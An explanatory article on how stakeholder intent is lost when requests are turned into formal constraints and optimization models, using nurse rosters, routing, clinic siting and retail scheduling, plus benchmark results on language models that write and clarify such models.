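# How stakeholder requests get lost when they are turned into formal constraints

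## From a spoken request to a formal constraint

Formalization means turning a request in ordinary language into a formula, rule or program that a machine can apply, and the word also refers to the result. Hospitals do it when they roster nurses by computer, benefit agencies when they put eligibility rules into software, and engineers when they write the code that scores a robot's behaviour. The stakeholders are the people who ask for such a system or have to live with its decisions. Their request is what they put into words. Their intent is what they would accept or reject on seeing the outcomes, whether or not anyone said it beforehand. The machine acts only on the formalization, so any part of the intent left out of it doesn't affect the decision.

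Much of the vocabulary comes from operations research, which applies mathematics to decisions such as staffing, stocking and routing. An invented case shows how the terms fit together. A head nurse has 12 weekend shifts to fill in the coming quarter, none of which overlap. The four nurses who can fill them are Ana and Ben, who work full-time, and Carla and Dev, who work half-time. The head nurse asks the hospital's analyst to "share the 12 weekend shifts fairly".

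### The parts of a formal model

The analyst begins with decision variables, the quantities whose values the solver sets. Google's *Get Started with OR-Tools for C++*, a beginner's guide to a free optimization toolkit, gives the usual way to match workers to tasks, which is to define one variable for each worker and task, equal to 1 if the worker does the task and 0 otherwise. Four nurses and 12 weekend shifts require 48 variables, and the number of weekend shifts a nurse works is the sum of that nurse's 12 variables.

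A constraint limits which solutions are allowed. In the roster, the four variables for each shift must add up to 1, so exactly one nurse works it. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as total cost. A feasible solution meets all the constraints, and an optimal solution is a feasible one with the best objective value. The solver is the program that finds an optimal solution.

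A hard constraint must hold in every permitted solution, while a soft constraint can be broken at a stated penalty, which the model adds to the objective. The rules of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015) contain both. The limit of one shift a day per nurse is hard. The rule that certain nurses work both days of a weekend or neither is soft and has a weight of 30. The rule on consecutive shifts has a weight of 15, so two penalties at that weight equal the penalty for one broken weekend. In the roster model that *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes, the penalty for missing some soft limits grows with the square of the miss, so two shifts over the limit add four times the penalty of one.

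A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, such as the hard constraints of a roster or a condition that a program's output must meet. A reward function is code that scores a learning agent's states and actions. The agent learns to maximize the total score, so the reward function plays roughly the same role as a solver's objective. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what somebody meant. The count of weekend shifts is only a proxy for the burden of weekend work, since a hard Saturday night and a quiet Sunday morning both count as one.

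### The chain of translation

The head nurse's wish goes through several translations before it becomes a printed roster. The intent is put into words, and the words become a problem statement, an orderly list of the decisions to make and the rules to respect. The statement becomes a symbolic model, the model becomes code that draws on data, and the code produces a decision. Other writers divide this process differently. Oral and Kettani (1993), who studied how operations researchers build and validate models, used four points: the managerial situation, the conceptual model, the formal model and the decision. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), which deals with models written by a language model, also has four: the problem written in natural language, the modelling rationale, the solver code and the solver's outcome. Oral and Kettani's starting point is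 better here because some of the loss happens before there is any text.

A spoken request leaves out some of what the user wants. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) gives the example "create a file at /some/path". This request doesn't specify what the file contains, who owns it or who may read it, though the user probably has views on some of this. The paper defines the intent as the set of all programs the user would accept, and notes that nobody can test directly whether a program belongs to that set. Only the user knows the set, and the paper assumes a user who cannot read the programming language. Even a good description will therefore usually lead to a specification that allows programs the user would reject.

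Another problem at this stage, besides omission, is that people state principles they do not follow in particular cases. For *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses from one retirement home. With no further context, all three wanted schedules that treat everyone equally. When discussing actual conflicts, however, they judged by need, and one would put a colleague's doctor's appointment before another's hairdresser's appointment. Three interviews are very few, but a second study, which used written scenarios with a larger group of healthcare workers, showed the same pattern. An analyst who wrote down only the nurses' general answer would have recorded their request accurately but misrepresented what they intended.

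Whoever turns a request into a problem statement has to choose one interpretation of it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader will keep one copy of each number and produce 1, 2, 3, 4. Another will remove every number that occurs more than once and produce 1, 3, 4. Technical terms can be misread just as easily as everyday ones. *VeriSimpl* (2026), which describes a system for checking optimization models, reports a shift-scheduling problem in which a misreading of "start time" produced a model that was internally consistent but described the wrong problem.

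Turning a spoken request into a formal constraint requires choices that ordinary language seldom makes explicit. One is whether a variable can take fractional values, which *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the modeller check by asking whether anyone can order 2.7 pallets. Another is whether a condition is hard or soft. *OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues modelling errors and presents a system to detect them, lists both softening a hard constraint and hardening a preference, along with the cruder error of minimizing what the client wanted to maximize. Modellers also treat the same kind of request differently. They usually make employees' requests for particular shifts soft, according to Wolbeck's (2019) literature review, *Fairness Aspects in Personnel Scheduling*, but the Yamanashi hospital treats them mainly as hard. A soft request also needs a numerical weight. *ASTOR* (2026)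 tests whether automated methods can find suitable weights for nurses who "slightly prefer", "prefer" or "strongly prefer" a shift, since these phrases rank the requests but don't specify how many slight preferences equal a strong one.

Correct mathematics can still turn into faulty code. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* mentions code that omits a constraint, gives a variable the wrong type, mishandles the solver's status or reports the wrong value. In the roster, a loop that stops at the eleventh shift would leave the twelfth without a nurse, although the formula covers all 12. Wrong data can cause similar problems even when the code is correct, for instance if the staff file still lists Carla as full-time.

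The solver then returns a roster that people have to work. Many rosters may tie for best, and the solver may return one that has Ana working three weekends in a row, which no formula ruled out. Staff often fix these problems themselves. A deputy planner told Uhde and colleagues that once the schedule is set, the team discusses it and looks for a solution that suits everybody. This helps the people on the ward but doesn't change the formula.

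### Three fair rosters

The head nurse's sentence has at least three readings that the analyst could write down in one line each.

| Reading of "fairly" | Condition | Ana (full-time) | Ben (full-time) | Carla (half-time) | Dev (half-time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | every nurse works 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares by contract | 4 for a full-time post, 2 for a half-time post | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
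| Evened out over two quarters, after a quarter of 6, 2, 2, 2 | last quarter plus this quarter makes 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two full posts and two half posts make three full-time equivalents, so 12 shifts come to four per full post. Over two quarters there are 24 shifts, or six for each nurse. Ana has already worked six, and the others have worked two each.

Each reading has support among people who write or study rosters. Equal counts match what the interviewed nurses said in general terms, and Uhde and colleagues observe that most scheduling algorithms implicitly assume equality. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Rostering Toolkit* (2025), a guide for nurses and managers in that Australian state, suggests basing the number of weekend and night shifts on full-time equivalents. Gerlach et al. (2025), who ran focus groups with Swiss nurses, also describe the fair distribution of weekend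 shifts as relative to employment level. Wolbeck gives a reason for taking the longer view: when what is being shared is scarce, it is hard to split fairly within a short period, and later periods can make up for it.

The sentence does not specify which reading is meant. The analyst has to pick one, and may pick equal counts without noticing the choice, because they are the easiest to write. Other readings cannot be expressed with these data. The Victorian toolkit also says that fairness means treating people according to their needs, but the roster model has no information about anyone's needs.

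### Too loose and too strict

Twelve shifts, each with one of four nurses, allow 4¹² = 16,777,216 rosters, which is few enough to count every outcome. *I* (intended) is the set of rosters that the stakeholder would accept, and *A* (admitted) is the set that the specification allows. The specification is right only if the two sets are the same. It is too loose if *A* contains a roster outside *I*, and too strict if *I* contains a roster outside *A*.

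Suppose the head nurse had contracts in mind and would accept any of the 207,900 rosters with counts of 4, 4, 2, 2. If the analyst forgets about fairness and requires only that each shift have one nurse, the specification is too loose, because it admits all 16.8 million rosters. If the analyst fixes the counts correctly but adds a rule that Ana never works two shifts in a row, which the head nurse does not care about, the specification is too strict. Requiring equal counts is both too loose and too strict, because it admits 369,600 rosters that the head nurse would reject and excludes all 207,900 that the head nurse would accept.

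Software specifications can have the same two faults. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate them with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. A specification that allows any position holding the number is too loose, and a verifier, a program that proves that code meets its specification, may then certify a wrong program. A specification that never allows −1 is too strict, and a correct program may fail to verify. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification with both faults, for a program that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character unchanged. The specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital, not necessarily the matching one, and it excluded valid inputs such as "+", yet the verifier accepted it.

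The technical literature uses the words "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but authors use them in opposite senses, so readers will need to check the definitions each time. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a specification sound if it admits only intended behaviour and complete if it admits all intended behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues use the words as Dai and colleagues do, while *Spec-Harness* pairs "completeness" with "correctness".

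| Fault | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | *Spec-Harness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too loose | incomplete | unsound | lacks completeness |
| Too strict | unsound | incomplete | lacks correctness |

Some papers use "sound" and "complete" with opposite meanings. Lahiri discusses a specification for the elements that two lists share, which an empty list always satisfies, and calls it sound but incomplete. Dai and colleagues discuss one that permits the answer "no such position" even where a position exists, and call it complete but unsound. Both specifications are too loose, and neither is also too strict. To avoid confusion, the text below uses "too loose" and "too strict".

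### Why a solver cannot notice

A silent failure is a formalization that runs without error but answers a different problem from the one intended. Lian and colleagues, who study optimization code written by language models, define it more narrowly, as code that runs and returns a feasible solution although the model omits part of the problem description. One of their examples is a delivery model without time windows, which sends trucks to customers who have already left. By their definition, none of the three rosters above would be a failure, since each satisfies the head nurse's sentence. By the broader definition, if the head nurse had one of them in mind, the other two are failures.

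A solver cannot detect that a model misstates the request, because it receives only variables, constraints, an objective and numbers. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists the 17 codes that this widely used commercial solver can report at the end of a run. "Optimal" means that the solver found a best solution of the model within its tolerances, "infeasible" that no solution meets all the constraints, and "unbounded" that the objective can improve without limit. Seven of the other 14 report that the run reached a user-set limit, such as one on time or memory, and the rest cover events such as numerical trouble or an interruption by the user. All the codes describe the model or the run, and none shows whether the model matches the request. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which examines solver programs written by language models, traces nearly all the wrong answers under its plain prompts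 to the translation from natural to formal language rather than to the solvers.

The solver's output reveals only some mistakes. If the analyst requires both equal counts and contract shares, no roster can satisfy them, and the solver reports the model as infeasible. But if the analyst asks for equal counts and as little weekend work as possible, and forgets the constraint that each shift needs a nurse, the solver returns 0, 0, 0, 0 with the status "optimal", and the ward has no nurse on any of the 12 shifts.

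## Requests that leave out what the model needs

Whoever turns a request into a model has to settle the questions that the request leaves open. Suppose a dispatcher asks for the shortest route for an electric van with a range of 20 km, which has to visit one stop 2 km west of its depot and another 10 km east, but does not say whether the van must come back. The model will either include a constraint that ends the route at the depot or omit it, so the person writing the model decides whether the van must return, perhaps without realizing there was a decision to make.

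| Order of stops | Without a return leg | With a return leg |
|---|---|---|
| West, then east | 2 + 12 = 14 km | 2 + 12 + 10 = 24 km |
| East, then west | 10 + 12 = 22 km | 10 + 12 + 2 = 24 km |

The best route is 14 km without the return leg, which is well within the van's range. The return leg brings the total to 24 km in either order, so the job is impossible.

If the dispatcher needs the van back and the analyst leaves out the return leg, the specification is too loose. The solver returns the 14 km route as optimal, and the van finishes at the eastern stop with 6 km of range left and 10 km to drive home. If the van could have stayed at the eastern stop overnight, but the analyst adds the return leg out of habit because textbook routes end where they start, the specification is too strict. The solver reports that the model is infeasible, and the dispatcher may send out an unnecessary second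 van. An infeasible result at least gives the dispatcher a reason to check the model. With a range of 25 km, the solver would return a 24 km route as optimal, and the dispatcher would probably never learn that 14 km was enough.

### When a request is complete

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, give a precise definition of a complete request. Let *P* be the request together with whatever the stakeholder has added since, and let *B*(*P*) be the set of plausible ways to fill in what *P* leaves open. Each completion *c* leads to a model structure φ(*P*, *c*), which includes the objective, the constraints and the decision variables. The request is complete if every plausible completion leads to the same structure:

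|{φ(*P*, *c*) : *c* ∈ *B*(*P*)}| = 1

The request doesn't say whether the van returns. Both readings are plausible and lead to different constraints, so the request is incomplete. It also omits the driver's name, but the analyst doesn't need to ask for it because the model is the same whoever drives.

A request can pass this test and still lack something important. If the dispatcher had left out the van's range, every plausible range would give a constraint with the same structure and a different number. The test also depends on which completions the analyst thinks of and considers plausible. An analyst who doesn't think of the van staying out overnight will regard the request as complete.

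### Hiding facts from language models

Ge and colleagues built a benchmark, OR-Clarify, to measure whether language models ask for missing facts before they write an optimization model. They split complete records of optimization problems into single facts. They kept the business setting and the numbers visible, but could hide facts about the objective, the constraints and the modelling assumptions unless the visible text already settled them. For example, 15,000 available production hours imply an upper limit, but a demand of 1,000 units does not show whether the factory must meet it exactly or may deliver some of it late.

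A pseudorandom procedure then hid about half of the eligible facts, producing 100 cases with 178 hidden facts. Of the hidden facts, 75 can change the problem itself (for example, whether a route returns to its start), 83 are substantive conditions (for example, whether unmet demand carries a penalty), and 20 are secondary (for example, whether a vehicle's schedule may run past midnight).

The tested model saw only the shortened description, but it could question a simulated user that had the hidden facts and answered only what it was asked. A judge gave no credit for vague catch-all questions. The tested model earned credit for a fact only if it asked about that fact, or put an explicit assumption about it to the user, before declaring itself ready to build the formal model.

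The best of the four language models in the main comparison, Opus-4.8, recovered all the important facts (those not classed as secondary) in 58.3% of runs. Per run, the models asked only about two to four questions and made between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions. Ge and colleagues record a silent assumption when a model treats one answer to an unconfirmed question as settled, for instance by stating that every route returns to the depot without checking.

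They also propose a questioning procedure, InterOPT, which separates finding gaps from deciding what to ask. At each turn, the language model searches the conversation for gaps in six categories, including objectives, time boundaries and whether a rule is hard or soft, and adds any it finds to a running list. It then either declares itself ready or drafts three questions, tied to open items on the list if there are any, and asks one. All the figures below come from one language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

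| Procedure | Form of question | Runs that recovered all important facts | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questioning | Free-form | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| InterOPT | Free-form | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Interview adapted from ORPilot | Free-form | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Plain questioning | Multiple choice | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| InterOPT | Multiple choice | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

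InterOPT did best with multiple-choice questions, but it used about four times as many questions as plain questioning did. With free-form questions, it did worse than the interview procedure of ORPilot, a modelling tool described below. The judge found that InterOPT stopped too early in 203 of its 500 free-form runs (40.6%). The list of gaps could not prevent this, because the procedure lets the model stop while items are still open, and the list may be empty only because the search missed something.

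Multiple-choice questions can also introduce errors. In 132 of 1,129 recorded choices under plain questioning, none of the three suggested answers fitted the facts, and the simulated user had to write a correction. Without that option, the user would have had to choose an answer that didn't fit.

Results with real dispatchers and planners would probably differ, though it is hard to tell in which direction. People often volunteer information, which would make the task easier, but they also misunderstand questions or don't know the answer. Every hidden fact in OR-Clarify was in the original record, so the benchmark can't measure how models deal with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

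### Repair from the text and repair by asking

OR-Clarify leaves the numbers in place, but real requests often omit those too. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) describes a system that checks the generated program for numbers that are not in the request. The language model guessed these numbers, so the system asks the user about them.

To test the system, the researchers took 1,723 problems from seven collections and replaced influential numbers with vague phrases such as "a certain rate". They checked whether the best objective value matched the original answer. When the program kept its guesses, the value matched in 5.6% to 34.2% of problems, depending on the collection. When the system asked questions, the value matched in 27.0% to 87.6%, with an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. The gain is large, but the simulated user always supplied the exact number,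 and the version with questions could also revise its remaining guesses after an answer. Questions about numbers do not help when the program's structure is wrong. When a weaker language model wrote the program, the share of matches in one collection fell from 87.6% to 44.4%.

A stakeholder may also misstate a fact, which is harder to detect because the description looks complete. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a production planner who reports the factory's regular capacity but forgets the scheduled overtime. The resulting model may recommend outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself.

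In one study, researchers had language models write invented stakeholder descriptions of known optimization problems. The descriptions contained deliberate errors and the hedged wording of people who are unsure of their facts. For instance, a budget of 100 might appear as "approximately 80". The word "approximately" suggests that the figure may be wrong but doesn't give the right one. A careful reader can correct the budget if another sentence gives the exact total, but otherwise someone has to ask the stakeholder.

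By this standard, 323 of the 414 test descriptions (78%) contained at least one error that nobody could reliably correct from the text alone. That share depends on how the researchers constructed the descriptions and isn't an estimate for real requests. These errors limit what better reading can achieve in this test, as the results for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash illustrate. The figures are the percentage of problems for which the final program returned the correct objective value.

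| Problem collection | Original description, no repair | Faulty description, no repair | Faulty description, repaired from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 88.7% | 31.2% | 45.4% |
| NLP4LP | 83.5% | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| MAMO-Complex | 58.4% | 39.9% | 49.4% |

Training a language model to repair such descriptions produced a larger gain. The best version reached 60.4% overall, with 85.3% on the descriptions that contained enough information and 53.4% on those that did not. A repair can match the right answer even when the text doesn't support it, so the 53.4% is not evidence that those descriptions were sufficient. A real planner could not tell a lucky guess from a wrong one. The same model located 94.7% of the errors that it could not reliably correct, which is more useful in practice because it shows what to ask about.

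She and colleagues therefore added a checker that decides whether a description needs questions, and an agent that asks them. The full system is called AMAO. The checker sent 320 of the 414 descriptions for questioning, including 286 of the 323 that needed it. With questioning, the share of correct solutions rose from 47.1% to 73.2%. She and colleagues calculated the higher figure by combining recorded results from separate stages. The answers again came from a simulated user, which here followed fixed rules.

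Even a correct answer can lead to errors if the agent rewrites the description carelessly. In a smaller test where the agent was not told to preserve the rest of the text, it corrected 99.4% of the missing facts, but only 84.0% of the descriptions were entirely correct. A planner who corrects the budget in such a system could lose a service requirement that was already right.

### Retail schedules without stable hours

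All these simulated users had a record to consult. In retail scheduling, the people who knew what was missing did not set up the model.

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how the clothing chain Gap scheduled its shop staff. The company forecast each store's sales for the week and used the forecast to set a budget of working hours. A program then filled those hours with employees who had said they were available. The resulting schedules changed from day to day and from week to week. Employees could enter the times they were unable to work, and managers took care to respect those limits. But none of the program's inputs expressed a need for similar hours each week, so the program did not take stability into account.

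Store managers reported that irregular start times made people late, and that staff who worked unpredictable hours knew less about the stock. The program also took no account of skills, so many managers rewrote its schedules by hand, and they could not easily copy a schedule from one week to the next. Headquarters discouraged these changes, and some staff there dismissed the managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that scheduling vendors promoted. Nobody recorded how long managers spent on corrections, so this time did not show up in the company's figures either.

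Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and executives' visits at short notice. This weakens one defence of the program, that unstable hours are unavoidable because shops have to match staffing to customer traffic.

The researchers then tested whether more stable schedules would hurt the business. The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, with 19 stores in the treatment group and 9 in the control group. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random, while three that had taken part in a pilot stayed in the treatment group. All 28 stores published schedules two weeks ahead and stopped using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began.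 The treatment stores added five practices:

- standard start and end times for shifts
- more consistent days and times for each employee
- a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core group
- an app for swapping shifts
- extra staff hours, in the 13 stores where an analysis suggested they would raise sales

The final analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem, 2022), found that the programme raised store productivity by 5.1%, with sales up 3.3% and labour down 1.8%. These are intent-to-treat estimates, which compare stores by their assigned group, regardless of how fully each manager carried out the changes. The sales estimate is considerably lower than the 7% increase in median sales given in the 2018 report.

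The trial is good evidence that the original schedules were worse than they had to be, even by the company's own measures of sales and labour. It can't isolate the effect of stable hours, because the treatment stores adopted the practices together. It also didn't test a better formalization, because Gap's software kept generating schedules as before and managers who wanted stable hours mostly overrode it. The schedules became only modestly more stable, and most employees did not get more hours, although about half of the part-timers wanted them.

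A less rigorous case supports the same conclusion. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Optimizing work schedules* (2015) reports that gross profits at the department store chain Belk rose 2% within a few months after people began overriding its automated schedules about half the time. There was no control group, so other changes at Belk could account for some or all of that rise.

Not every scheduling model should include a rule for stable hours. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Craft Schedules That Work for Everyone* lists seven aspects of a schedule that matter to workers, including flexibility, predictability, time off and the number of hours. In online reviews of their employers, retail and food service workers mention flexibility far more often than predictability, although many people assume they care most about predictability. How often workers mention something is an imperfect measure of how much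 it matters to them. Still, an analyst who guessed at the missing requirement at Gap could easily have written a constraint that made schedules rigid for people who wanted room to change them. The article advises asking employees first, which it describes as surprisingly rare.

### Structuring the problem before modelling it

Some operations researchers had long argued that the difficulty starts before the mathematics. Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of the field, argued in the 1970s that managers face "messes", his term for systems of problems that affect one another, rather than separate problems with clear edges. An analyst extracts a problem from the mess by leaving things out, and the best solution to that problem may do little for the mess or make it worse. Gap's schedules fit this description well. Short, irregular hours kept the labour budget down, but 49% of the part-timers in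 the trial's employee survey had a second job, and some of them could not stay late when a store needed them.

Peter Checkland, a British systems researcher, found in projects with managers that they often could not state a system's objective or did not agree on one, although engineering methods took the objective as given. In response, he developed soft systems methodology, which delays any choice of objective. Participants first describe the situation, often in a drawing that includes the people and their disagreements. They then write short definitions of what the system is for, each from a stated point of view. For each definition, they work out which activities it would require, compare these with what actually happens, and discuss which changes they could accept.

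For a shop, one definition might describe scheduling as a way to match paid hours to expected sales. Another, from an employee's point of view, might describe it as a way to provide an income and a week they can plan around. An analyst who has both definitions is unlikely to leave out stable hours by accident, but still has to decide how much they should count when goals conflict.

Checkland's methodology belongs to a family that operations researchers call problem structuring methods. She and colleagues compare their own work with this literature and point out that problem structuring helps a group develop a shared definition of the problem, while AMAO tries to recover a definition that the user is assumed to have already. Problem structuring methods therefore suit cases in which people disagree or are undecided, but they take time and a skilled facilitator. The evidence for them comes mostly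 from case studies, because it is hard to compare how the same organizational dispute would go with and without the method.

Interview agents automate the part of this work that a consultant does with a single client. Xie (2026) presents ORPilot as a tool for real business problems. In it, a language model interviews the user before any modelling begins, asking at most one question per turn and keeping a running summary of the problem. The interview ends once the objective, decisions, constraints and data requirements are clear. The user then receives a summary and can correct it before the system requests data or writes code.

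The summary proved useful in a test on a supply chain with 500 customers and 500 products. The agent had wrongly assumed that production costs, holding costs, revenues and storage limits changed over time, and that the warehouses started with stock. The user corrected these assumptions. Such a summary states assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden, so that somebody can easily reject them. But it works only if the reader notices what is wrong, and the test problem already existed in full mathematical form. A shop manager may see nothing wrong with "revenue is indexed by period", and might do better with a question about a concrete example.

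ORPilot, AMAO and InterOPT all direct their questions to whoever made the request. At Gap, that would probably have been someone at headquarters, who could have answered every question about forecasts, budgets and availability without mentioning stable hours.

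## Complete requests turned into the wrong optimization model

A complete request can still be turned into the wrong optimization model. An analyst or language model with all the facts can still write a minus sign where a plus belongs, or leave a rule out of the code. There is now a fair amount of data on such errors, because language models write optimization models fast enough for experts to collect and check thousands of them. Most of the tests below used problems whose authors intended them to be complete, although some probably weren't.

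### Four families of error

*OptArgus* (May 2026) sorts modelling errors into 83 types and four families: objective, variable, constraint and implementation. The first three cover mathematical formulations that depart from the text, and the fourth covers code that departs from a correct formulation. If the code faithfully copies a wrong formula, the experts count only the error in the formula.

A reversed sign is a simple example of an objective error. Suppose a warehouse wants to minimize the total cost of shipping, storage and shortages, and each missing unit costs 50. If the shortage term has a minus sign, the calculated total falls by 50 for every unit the warehouse fails to deliver, so the solver leaves as many orders unfilled as the constraints allow. This error is often harder to spot than a missing term, because someone skimming the formula would see that it minimizes cost and includes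 shortages.

A common variable error is to let a count take fractional values. A firm that has to move 250 tonnes in trucks that carry 24 tonnes each needs 11 trucks. A formulation that allows fractional trucks gives 10.42, which understates the cost, and if the dispatcher rounds down to 10, the last 10 tonnes are left behind. With 240 tonnes, the error has no effect because the answer is 10 trucks either way. The opposite error is also possible, as when a formulation allows only whole kilograms of an ingredient that the factory can measure to the gram.

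Constraint errors often involve small words, as when "exactly" becomes "at most" or "every period" becomes "some period". The formulation may also include only part of a rule. In one example from *OptArgus*, a machine overhaul has to run without interruption, but the formulation requires only the right total number of days, so the solver may spread them over separate weeks.

In the implementation family, the formulation may contain a rule that the code never passes to the solver. For example, an inventory plan needs the rule that closing stock equals opening stock plus production minus demand. If the programmer leaves this rule out of the code, nothing links one month's stock to the next, and the solver can fill December's orders with goods that nobody produced.

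### Exactly two clinics

Whether such an error shows up in the answer depends on the data. Suppose a health authority can open a clinic at site A for 5 million and another at site B for 7 million. It asks the analyst to "open exactly two clinics", because it doesn't want the district to depend on a single building. Each clinic can treat 100 patients a day, and the model requires enough places for everyone.

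Let *a* and *b* each equal 1 if the authority opens the corresponding site and 0 otherwise. The correct constraint is *a* + *b* = 2. The analyst instead writes *a* + *b* ≤ 2, which excludes nothing because there are only two sites.

| Patients a day | Best solution with "exactly two" | Best solution with "at most two" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | A and B, cost 12 | A alone, cost 5 |
| 150 | A and B, cost 12 | A and B, cost 12 |

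With 80 patients, the faulty model opens one clinic at a cost of 5, although the authority intended to open two for 12. With 150 patients, one clinic is too small, so the capacity constraint forces both open and the faulty model gives the same solution as the correct one. An analyst who tests only the second case will see the right clinics and the right cost and conclude that the model is correct. If patient numbers later fall to 80 and somebody runs the model again, its solution will be to close site B.

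The same thing can happen with any specification that is too loose. Let *I* again be the set of intended solutions and *A* the set that the specification admits, and suppose that *A* contains all of *I* and something more. If *c*(*x*) is the cost of solution *x*, then

min {*c*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *A*} ≤ min {*c*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *I*}

The two sides are equal whenever one of the optimal solutions in *A* also belongs to *I*. Matching optimal values therefore show only that none of the extra solutions was better than the best intended one on this dataset. An extra solution may be better on another dataset.

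*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) describes an aircraft assignment problem that a language model formulated with only two of the four reference constraints. The formulation lacked the capacity limit and the rule that certain variables must be 0 or 1, yet it reached exactly the reference optimum.

Comparing answers can also reject a correct model. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, describe a plant that makes gearbox housings, with a profit of $120 each, and brackets, with a profit of $90 each. The plant has ten machine-hours and eight inspection hours available. A housing takes two machine-hours, a bracket takes one, and each takes one hour of inspection. The best plan is 2 housings and 6 brackets, for a profit of $780. A model that states profit in a currency worth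 a tenth of a dollar returns 7,800 and the same plan, so a program that compares only the profit figures would mark it wrong.

In the plant example, prices can also hide a missing constraint. If the formulation omits the inspection limit, the best plan becomes 10 brackets for $900, and the comparison reveals the error. But if housings earned $140 and brackets $60, the best plan would be 5 housings for $700 with or without the limit, because that plan needs only five hours of inspection.

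### What experts found in 6,292 outputs

*OptArgus* measured how often wrong optimization models reach right answers, using 484 problems from five public collections. Six specialists in operations research had checked that each problem was unambiguous and had a correct reference model, so gaps in the text should not explain the errors. Thirteen language models each wrote a formulation and code for every problem. Experts reviewed all 6,292 outputs by hand and judged 2,084 of them (33%) to be wrong.

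| Family | Types in the taxonomy | Outputs with such an error | Of these, from Qwen3-4b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | 92 | 13 |
| Variable | 18 | 1,126 | 94 |
| Constraint | 31 | 571 | 40 |
| Implementation | 16 | 675 | 397 |

One output can have errors in several families, so the counts add up to more than 2,084. The high number of implementation errors is mostly due to one small language model, Qwen3-4b, which made such errors in 82% of its outputs. Variable errors are common in nearly all the models tested, and objective errors are rare.

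The taxonomy's variable family includes redundant variables and failure to exploit symmetry, which usually slow the solver down without changing which solutions it may return. The experts labelled the outputs only by family, so the data don't show how many of the 1,126 outputs in this family had these milder errors.

Of the 6,292 outputs, 4,788 matched the reference value, but the experts judged 580 of these (12%) to be wrong. Checking only the answer would therefore have missed 28% of all faulty outputs. The error rate among matching outputs varied widely across the thirteen language models, as five of them show.

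| Language model | Matched the reference value | Fully correct | Wrong among the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B matched more answers than any other model but came seventh when experts judged the whole output. Its developers trained it for optimization modelling with feedback from a solver. This feedback may reward a right answer even when the formulation is wrong, which would explain the gap, but the labels aren't enough to confirm this. A buyer who compared these systems by their answers alone would choose one that gets the optimization model wrong more than a quarter of the time.

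These rates don't describe the strongest language models, even those of spring 2026. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro because the 484 problems were fairly easy for these models, which would have made too few errors to study. The researchers expected such models to fail on much harder problems, but experts would have needed far more time to label those results.

### RetailOpt-190

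In February 2026, Lian and colleagues published a harder test, RetailOpt-190, together with ReLoop, their system for writing and checking optimization code. In each of the test's 190 problems, a retailer must decide how much of each product to order, and when, to minimize total cost. The base case has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. The researchers changed it in 38 ways, for instance by cutting storage to 30% of its normal level, requiring orders of at least 300 units or stopping production during peak demand. They then made five versions of each variation with different numbers.

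The problem is difficult because the rules interact. Demand for the basic product peaks at about 1,300 units a period, while the factory can make only 800, so the retailer has to build up stock in advance. But the goods expire, and storage is limited. If a formulation gets the shelf life wrong, its orders and storage will also be wrong.

An answer counts as correct if the program agrees with the reference on whether the problem is feasible and returns a cost within 0.01% of the reference cost. The table gives results for code the language model wrote directly, then results with ReLoop. Two older collections, MAMO-ComplexLP and IndustryOR, provide a comparison.

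| Language model | RetailOpt-190: feasible | RetailOpt-190: correct | MAMO-ComplexLP: correct | IndustryOR: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% → 100.0% | 22.6% → 31.1% | 70.4% → 79.8% | 66.0% → 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% → 97.4% | 0.5% → 5.8% | 60.1% → 62.6% | 50.0% → 62.0% |
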